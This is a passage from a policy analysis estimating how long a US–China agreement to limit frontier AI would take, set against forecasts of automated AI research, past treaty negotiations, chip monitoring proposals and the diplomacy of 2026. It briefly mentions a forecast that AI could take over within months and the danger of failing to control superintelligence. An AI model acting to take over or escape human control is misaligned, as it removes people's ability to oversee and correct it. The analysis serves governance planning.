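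The safeguards record may still be useful because an AI agreement would also need inspections of civilian facilities, and the 9.4 years show how long those can take to arrange. Guest assumed that governments could work out the details of verification during the talks, but had not studied how long this usually takes.

Guest also regretted leaving out the preparatory period. Counting that period fairly adds more than five years to the nine-month negotiation of the Outer Space Treaty. If governments opened talks on AI before agreeing on how to define a dangerous training run, they would have to settle the definition during the negotiation.

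### The Bristol follow-up

Later in 2023, the Bristol AI Safety Centre asked whether four years would be soon enough, in *How long will reaching a Risk Awareness Moment and CHARTS agreement take?* (CHARTS was Guest's name for the agreement.) The centre first guessed that frightened governments would need only one to two years, especially if they agreed on principles and settled the details later. But it used Guest's four years because Guest had studied the question more thoroughly.

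The shorter figure is therefore an intuition, and past treaties only partly support it. In 1966, governments did leave detailed rules on rescue and liability for later agreements. But those rules did not concern inspections, and the agreement Guest described could not work without inspections.

The centre estimated at least a 40 percent chance of having enough time. It relied on a review of forecasts that gave a median date of 2045 for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth from 2 or 3 percent a year to more than 20 percent. The centre also thought that about two years before then, economies might become too dependent on AI to restrict it.

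A median arrival date of 2045 for transformative AI would leave governments until about 2043. If it arrived in 2028, the deadline would be 2026. The 40 percent estimate is therefore out of date for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed a great deal, but no one seems to have replaced Guest's forecast of negotiating time with a more thorough one.

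### How soon powerful AI may arrive

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). In autumn 2025, the company set an earlier goal of building a "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reached that goal on schedule in September 2026. The 2028 system is supposed to work under human supervision, so it might not replace human researchers altogether.

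The AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, expects a more demanding milestone even sooner. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also estimated a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

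The main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself might account for 80 percent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from this and other trends in several ways and got dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Those results are less independent than they look, because several use the same estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. METR was unsure of its own estimate and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of the current pace at less than 4 percent, and the group was not sure why the model had been wrong.

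The group's forecasts had already moved several times that year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Brendan Halstead still saw a 40 percent chance that this milestone, the easier of the two, would come after January 2030. By November, he and the other forecasters all expected the harder milestone in 2027.

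Others think the group's timeline is somewhat too short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The same article reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months.

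Recent forecasting errors are a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, for example, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

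Todd's rule of thumb is that when company leaders promise something in six months, it can be expected in six to eighteen. OpenAI restated its 2028 goal eighteen months ahead, so the same proportions would give a date between March 2028 and March 2031. The rule is based on much shorter promises, but this range is probably a better guide than the target itself.

### The case for longer estimates

Forecasters erred in one direction over 18 months, but they may not keep doing so. Most of the forecasts that Todd scored were about test results and revenue, which can rise quickly without AI taking over research. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by this point.

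Speeding up some steps of research can leave the others as bottlenecks. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI, but it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than those measures. People there still choose the research priorities and which results to pursue. Mowshowitz adds that when progress is accelerating, a small error in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the predicted date.

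Dates in the 2030s therefore remain possible, and 2045 is not absurd, although the review that supports that date predates most of the evidence. A government that planned only for 2027 might accept a weak agreement when it had time to negotiate a better one. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it fails either when events come in 2027 or when they take longer.

### Talks that begin on 1 January 2027

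The table gives the dates that would result if governments opened formal talks on 1 January 2027 and worked at the pace of one of the earlier treaties. It also gives dates based on Guest's forecast, assuming that the risk awareness moment falls on the day talks open.

| Pace | Signature | Entry into force | Oversight working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | September 2027 | June 2028 | December 2028 to June 2029 |
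| Seabed Treaty | November 2028 | March 2030 | September 2030 to March 2031 |
| Environmental Modification Convention | November 2029 | April 2031 | October 2031 to April 2032 |
| Guest's average without safeguards | April 2030 | October 2030 | April to October 2031 |
| Guest's estimate | January 2031 | July 2031 | January to July 2032 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | January 2036 | December 2047 | June to December 2048 |
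| Chemical Weapons Convention | late 2039 | early 2044 | mid-2044 to early 2045 |

For the five treaties, the third column adds the actual time from signature to entry into force. For the two rows based on Guest, it adds six months, because Guest thought it 70 percent likely that governments would be following most of the agreement by then, formally or informally. The last column adds the six to twelve months that the Bristol AI Safety Centre expected governments would need to put oversight into practice. This step is hypothetical for the three fast treaties, which created no inspectorate.

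Governments would sign an AI agreement before OpenAI's target of March 2028 only if they worked at the pace of the Outer Space Treaty, and the agreement would still enter into force about three months after that date. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in the first half of 2027, governments would not sign in time at any of these paces. By the end of 2030, they would have signed at the pace of any of the three fast treaties, but an agreement that followed the pace of the Environmental Modification Convention would not yet be in force. With a deadline of 2045, they would sign in time even at the pace of the slow treaties, though an agreement that followed the pace of the Law of the Sea Convention would still lack the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

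The dates in the space row are probably too early for a new subject. The Space Studies Institute counts serious work from 1962 and estimates about five years, which would move entry into force from June 2028 to early 2032. Any delay in opening talks would push back every date in the table.

Single dates don't show how uncertain Guest was. Guest thought of the estimate as a roughly lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that makes very slow talks more likely than a symmetrical one would. A curve of this kind with its midpoint at four years and 90 percent of its area between two and eight years gives the following chances of signature.

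| Signature by | Guest's estimate | Same spread around 3.3 years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | under 1% | about 1% |
| End of 2028 | 5% | 12% |
| End of 2029 | 25% | 41% |
| End of 2030 | 50% | 68% |
| End of 2034 | 95% | 98% |

Dropping the safeguards class makes a large difference for a deadline in 2029 or 2030, but almost none for March 2028. All these figures assume serious talks take place and succeed. With Guest's estimate of a 40 percent chance of serious talks, the chance of signature by the end of 2030 falls from 50 to 20 percent.

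The curve seems to assign too little probability to fast negotiations. It would have given the Outer Space Treaty less than one chance in ten thousand of being finished in nine months, and seven of the eighteen negotiations compared earlier produced a signed treaty within two years. But the eighteen were chosen for their contrasts, and of the seven, only New START had on-site inspections, which were largely carried over from an earlier treaty. A very low chance of signature by 2028 is reasonable for the agreement Guest described, but probably too low for a more limited one.

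### From signature to working inspections

An agreement that depends on inspections does not restrain much until inspectors can start work. The Bristol AI Safety Centre was fairly optimistic about how long this would take because governments have often created verification bodies quickly. The chemical weapons inspectorate began work soon after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Governments set up the bodies for the nuclear test ban and the Open Skies Treaty (which allows observation flights over members' territory) in the same year they signed each treaty.

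These examples are less encouraging when the time is counted from signature, since setting up an organisation is much easier than giving it the right to enter a foreign facility. The treaty that created the chemical weapons inspectorate took more than four years to enter into force. The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, took effect only in 2002, and the test ban treaty is still not in force.

Governments could shorten the wait for oversight by preparing during the talks. The International Atomic Energy Agency existed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it more to inspect, and an AI agreement could likewise use an existing body. Chip makers could switch on monitoring before any law required it. The Bristol AI Safety Centre thought that, with such preparation, oversight might begin one to three months after an agreement took effect.

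The agreement might also start without ratification. Guest thought it at least 40 percent likely that governments would begin with something less formal than a treaty. They could instead apply a treaty provisionally, as they did with the revised seabed mining rules in 1994. Either method could shorten the time in the third column of the table by months or years, but inspectors would still lack the tools they need if the monitoring technology was not ready.

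### Slowing AI to make time for talks

The time available also depends on AI companies and governments, because the AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In late November 2026, he proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research.

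A 60-day waiting period would add little negotiating time. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Four months is less than half the time it took to negotiate the Outer Space Treaty. An extra year would have been enough to negotiate that treaty, and two years would have been just enough for the Seabed Treaty.

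In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project reverses the usual order by calling for a pause in AI research and development before negotiations. The pause would start as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a longer slowdown. If that failed because China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

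Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, the United States could not pause alone for the four years that Guest expected a full agreement to take. China would also have to slow down during the talks, which would require at least a provisional agreement near the start.

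## How closely an AI agreement would resemble the fast cases

Only a narrow AI agreement would closely resemble the three fast treaties. The United States and China could probably write rules for reporting AI incidents to each other, or for keeping nuclear weapons under human control, in less than a year. A limit on training frontier models, the most capable ones, would be more like the Chemical Weapons Convention, because both governments would be giving up something valuable and neither would take the other's word that it had complied.

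### Three proposals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that governments stop companies from building superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, and they think the halt might last decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² would need its approval. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

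Under the same plan, anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 unmonitored H100s would take about two years to reach the upper limit and about a week to reach the lower one.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty. Developers could still train models above a computing threshold, but auditors would examine the model, the company's security and its management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

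Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a computing limit like the one in the first proposal and asks how governments would later relax it. Finke reviewed existing treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The drafters of the fast treaties did not need such criteria, because nobody hoped to lift bans like the one on putting nuclear weapons on the Moon. Most supporters of an AI limit expect to lift it eventually, so negotiators would also have to agree on how to do that.

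### Who would have to agree

Scher and colleagues' plan resembles the superpower-led treaties in that it would put the United States and China on an executive council and limit how many governments must consent to an amendment.

An agreement between only the United States and China would be enough only at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limit elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly all other states, with sanctions for some that refuse. Finke assumes that China and every NATO member would sign, for a total of 33 governments, slightly more than the 28 that worked on the Outer Space Treaty.

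The two leaders would also need help from Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. American negotiators had a similar problem in 1966, when they could not promise the Soviet Union access to tracking stations in other countries. China would also not accept Taiwan as a separate party to the agreement.

A forum open to everyone would probably add disputes over benefits. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI processors to give every country a basic amount of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said every country should have the chance to build AI on its own terms. These requests are reasonable, but of the negotiations compared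 earlier, none with a serious dispute over benefits led to a signed agreement in under three years.

### What the two governments would give up

A ban on superintelligence would be a little like the ban on weapons on the Moon, because it would prohibit something nobody has. But governments would also have to stop the training and research that lead to superintelligence, which American and Chinese companies are already doing. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as their upper limit allows, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

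Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its lead in AI, that companies and financial markets would bear costs, and that inspections might leak secrets. The world would also miss out on some useful AI.

China's main worry would instead be getting stuck in second place. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it there permanently. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to hold China's AI back, so that Beijing prefers a mutual deal to no deal.

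How much each country gave up would depend on the kind of limit. If both slowed down by the same proportion, the United States would keep its lead, which Finke estimates is currently about seven months. If both accepted a ceiling that they had already passed, the American lead in training new models would disappear. The chemical weapons negotiators argued for years about a similar problem, how fast large and small stockpiles should shrink.

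### What inspectors would need to see

None of the three fast treaties gave inspectors access to factories or laboratories. The plan by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to AI chips, at least at first. To find hidden chips, governments would also use intelligence agencies, reports of unusual power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Challenge inspections were the most difficult issue in the chemical weapons talks.

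Checking compliance would in one way be easier than looking for chemical weapons, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Only a few companies can make them, so inspectors could track the chips from the factory. Research would be much harder to monitor, since developing a better training method may take only a few people and a modest computer. For this part of the ban, Scher and colleagues rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Better methods would also reduce the number of chips a violator would need to hide.

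The conditional treaty would depend on tests of what a model can do, and Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers still consider such testing an immature science. Britain's AI institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that does poorly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Researchers also disagree about whether governments should have to show that a model is dangerous or developers should have to show that it is safe.

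Governments would therefore have to agree on who interprets the tests before giving anyone the power to stop a national project. Chemical weapons negotiators argued similarly over who should decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

### Principles and definitions

The United States and China have much less existing text to copy than the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty, who could take much of theirs from the UN General Assembly's 1963 declaration. In 2024 the two countries affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China's summary of the leaders' meeting in September 2026 extended the idea, stating that "AI must be kept under human control" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). That could mean that an officer must approve every missile strike, or that no company may train a model it might be unable to shut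 down, and the two readings would lead to completely different treaties.

Drafters would also need to define a dangerous training run. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed computing thresholds for international agreements ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would also go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. One proposal has governments review the threshold every year, but Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions might be necessary every couple of months. At that rate, governments would revise it four times during a negotiation as short as the one on outer space, and 17 times during one as long as the environmental modification talks.

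Supporters of an AI treaty often reply that governments can work out the details once they share a goal. They point out that trade negotiators start with a general wish for more trade and learn during the talks what each side will refuse to give up. They therefore think it is too early to say that China or the United States would never agree, since either might accept an unwelcome rule in return for something else. On this view, the pandemic agreement has weak commitments because governments never decided what it was for. Nuclear arms control did better because most governments wanted to prevent a nuclear war and could address testing, proliferation and missiles in separate treaties.

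This is a good argument for starting talks, but not for expecting them to finish quickly. By 1980 the superpowers agreed that a chemical weapons treaty should ban production and stockpiles, but they needed seven more years to agree on compulsory inspections. In 1946 both had proposed eliminating nuclear weapons, but the United States wanted international controls first and the Soviet Union wanted disarmament first. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968. A shared goal saves a lot of time only when governments also broadly agree on how to check that everyone is pursuing it.

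### What companies control

Governments owned almost everything that the fast treaties restricted, such as rockets and nuclear weapons, but private companies own most of the leading AI models and the data centres used to train them. Chemical companies took little part in the chemical weapons talks until 1986, whereas AI companies are already trying to influence the rules on AI.

AI executives disagree about how fast development should proceed. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. In September, President Donald Trump brought leading executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

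Companies could save governments a lot of time by letting auditors in before any treaty requires it. But once training is limited, Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would lift the limit, whether or not the danger has passed.

The table compares four possible agreements on these points.

| | Incident channel | Human control of nuclear weapons | Audits above a computing threshold | Ban on large training runs |
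|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments needed | two | two at first, then other nuclear powers | those with frontier developers | two at first, nearly all within a few years |
| What they give up | some secrecy | very little | the final say over their own developers | much of their progress in AI |
| Verification | none | hardly possible | audits of models and companies | chip monitoring and inspections |
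| Principles agreed | partly | yes | no | no |
| Terms to define | "incident" | few | the threshold and the tests | the threshold and the banned research |
| Role of companies | they report incidents | small | they admit auditors | they stop some of their main work |
| Closest earlier case | nuclear accident convention | Outer Space Treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |

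The agreements in the first two columns are the ones that could realistically be negotiated quickly. Neither would do much to slow the development of more capable AI, although an incident channel might warn governments earlier that they needed to slow it.

### Whether the incentives will ever align

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that any set of rules would suit every major government, and criticizes much of the work on treaty design for assuming that such rules exist and researchers only have to find them. The United States can regulate its own companies without anyone's help, so it has little to gain from a treaty. Smaller powers have little leverage over the two leaders. Verification would expose models and training methods that both governments increasingly guard as strategic assets. Better monitoring technology makes inspections possible but doesn't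 give either government a reason to want them.

Leicht also thinks AI will change so much during the talks that governments will repeatedly revise their views of its importance, and each revision could undo earlier compromises. The EU's AI Act, for example, began as technical legislation on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, senior politicians took over. They had little reason to trust the bargains officials had made, and they almost let the act fail.

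Leicht therefore expects governments to act only after AI has done obvious harm, or after competition has become too expensive. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the main example. By then Britain could no longer afford a naval race, and the United States had little need for more ships.

The Washington Naval Treaty is an exception to the rule that agreements that require large sacrifices take years. The conference opened on 12 November 1921, and five governments signed on 6 February 1922, although the largest navies had to scrap dozens of battleships. Battleships were few and very hard to hide, so the treaty needed no inspectorate. The biggest data centres are hard to hide too, but unlike battleships, they can become far more powerful through better software. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

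The fast treaties partly support Leicht. Soviet policy changed in 1963 and again in 1987, mostly for reasons unrelated to the draft under discussion, and agreements followed. But governments wrote the Outer Space Treaty before anyone had landed on the Moon, so they can sometimes act in advance when they have to give up little.

Leicht wrote before the diplomacy of 2026, which supports the argument only in part. American officials proposed the incident channel, so the United States does want something from China on AI, but Trump still opposes global rules. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but they give two reasons not to wait for a disaster. Humanity might not recover from a failure to control a superintelligent system, and monitoring will become harder as chips spread to more places. If they are right, a disaster that aligned the incentives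 could come too late for a treaty.

### The diplomacy of autumn 2026

Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that the two governments held their first AI dialogue that month while Trump rejected guardrails in public.

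After the summit, the two governments published almost identical sentences announcing a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in or by November, and a communication channel for incidents (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese text still called it AI. More seriously, as Berkowitz points out, it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

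Lonergan classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They are not arms control because they neither limit AI nor include verification.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Earlier that week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. At the summit Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

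The next day, Bessent announced a further understanding in a television interview, which AsiaOne covered in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said it required human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said it applied to any "major military operation". The difference would matter in a treaty, because a drone selecting a target would be making a military decision but not launching a major operation. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

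The United Nations has a separate process. In June its scientific panel on AI warned of possible catastrophic harm, and in July governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments at the Barbados summit to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

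The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries would need common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The American and Chinese governments have agreed least on these subjects. A framework does not have to be a binding treaty, which makes the one-year deadline somewhat more realistic.

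### The stage these talks have reached

The United States and China are well behind where the United States and the Soviet Union were in May 1966. By then the Assembly had adopted its declaration of principles, and within days of Johnson's statement Goldberg gave the Soviet mission a written twelve-point outline. No such outline has become public in the AI talks.

The July 1974 summit is a closer match. Nixon and Brezhnev agreed there to hold talks on environmental modification, and their governments produced identical drafts thirteen months later. But the two leaders had already decided that the talks were meant to prevent the military use of a technology. The 2026 dialogue is meant only for exchanging views, so it is probably at an earlier stage.

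An agreement to talk does not always lead to a draft. The 1974 summit also produced a joint initiative on chemical weapons, but no draft came of it.

The UN process looks more like the start of the law of the sea negotiations because it is also open to every country, covers a broad subject, and has already attracted requests for a share of the benefits.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also had tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle there, so AI might not get much of their time.

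### Ways to save time

Governments could agree on principles first, as they did for outer space. A short declaration might commit both countries to human control of nuclear weapons and to testing frontier models before release, and later drafters could reuse its wording. But a declaration also takes time, and the one on outer space passed more than a year after the first draft. Leaders who have signed a declaration may also feel less pressure to accept binding limits. And when principles are vague, a disagreement can go unnoticed until late in the talks, as happened with the phrase "equal conditions" in 1966.

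A short treaty with technical annexes would let governments sign before they had agreed on every number. Scholefield and colleagues favour a flexible structure for this reason, with some measures that governments could adopt immediately and others that could change as research improved. The risk is that governments defer the main dispute to an annex, as they did with the pandemic agreement. An AI treaty that took effect before they had agreed on its computing threshold would not restrain anyone.

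A small council could update the threshold faster than a conference of all the parties. But a council of the United States and China would write rules for everyone else, and some governments might refuse to join, as France did with the Seabed Treaty and the Environmental Modification Convention.

Finke proposes postponing the question of when an AI limit should end. The limit would last for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Governments have tended to spend about half as long bargaining over agreements with an end date as over those without one, so a fixed period might also shorten the talks. But companies expecting the limit to expire could spend the period preparing to race ahead and concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

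Finke's plan would also let a government withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke wants to reassure governments that they would not have to stay bound while an outsider overtook them. But the remaining parties could hardly negotiate a replacement agreement in four months.

The United States could use an executive agreement, which does not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. This is not always faster. In May 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty on missile defences, which went to the Senate, and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, which went to both houses of Congress for approval by majority vote. Both took effect on 3 October. An executive agreement would help most if a treaty had the support of a majority of the Senate but not two thirds.

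But such agreements can be fragile. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never went to the Senate as a treaty, and the United States left it three years later under a new president. Leicht considers the deal one of the more effective attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but also a warning that such arrangements may not last. A president would probably also need a new law to stop private companies from training large models, whatever form the agreement took.

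Governments could also apply the terms provisionally, before ratification. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it agreed to apply the rules at once, and inspectors arrived two weeks before the convention legally bound the country. This was possible because the inspectorate had existed for sixteen years. An AI agreement would have no such body unless governments created one in advance. A state can also usually end provisional application by announcing that it will not join, so its rivals might hesitate to stop valuable work in return for a provisional commitment.

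The remaining method is to prepare now. Leicht recommends keeping short, narrow proposals "in the drawer" that leaders could adopt in part during a crisis. Scher and colleagues have written a complete treaty and a plan for introducing it in stages. Guidelines written in advance similarly helped the drafters of the nuclear accident convention.

Preparing verification would probably save more time than preparing text. Governments could test chip monitoring at a few data centres, as they once tested inspections at their own chemical plants. The trials would cost money and might reveal secrets. Drafts also go out of date. Scher and colleagues based their limits on the models and chip prices of 2025, and they expect that by the time an agreement took effect, a model trained at their upper limit would be more capable, perhaps much more.
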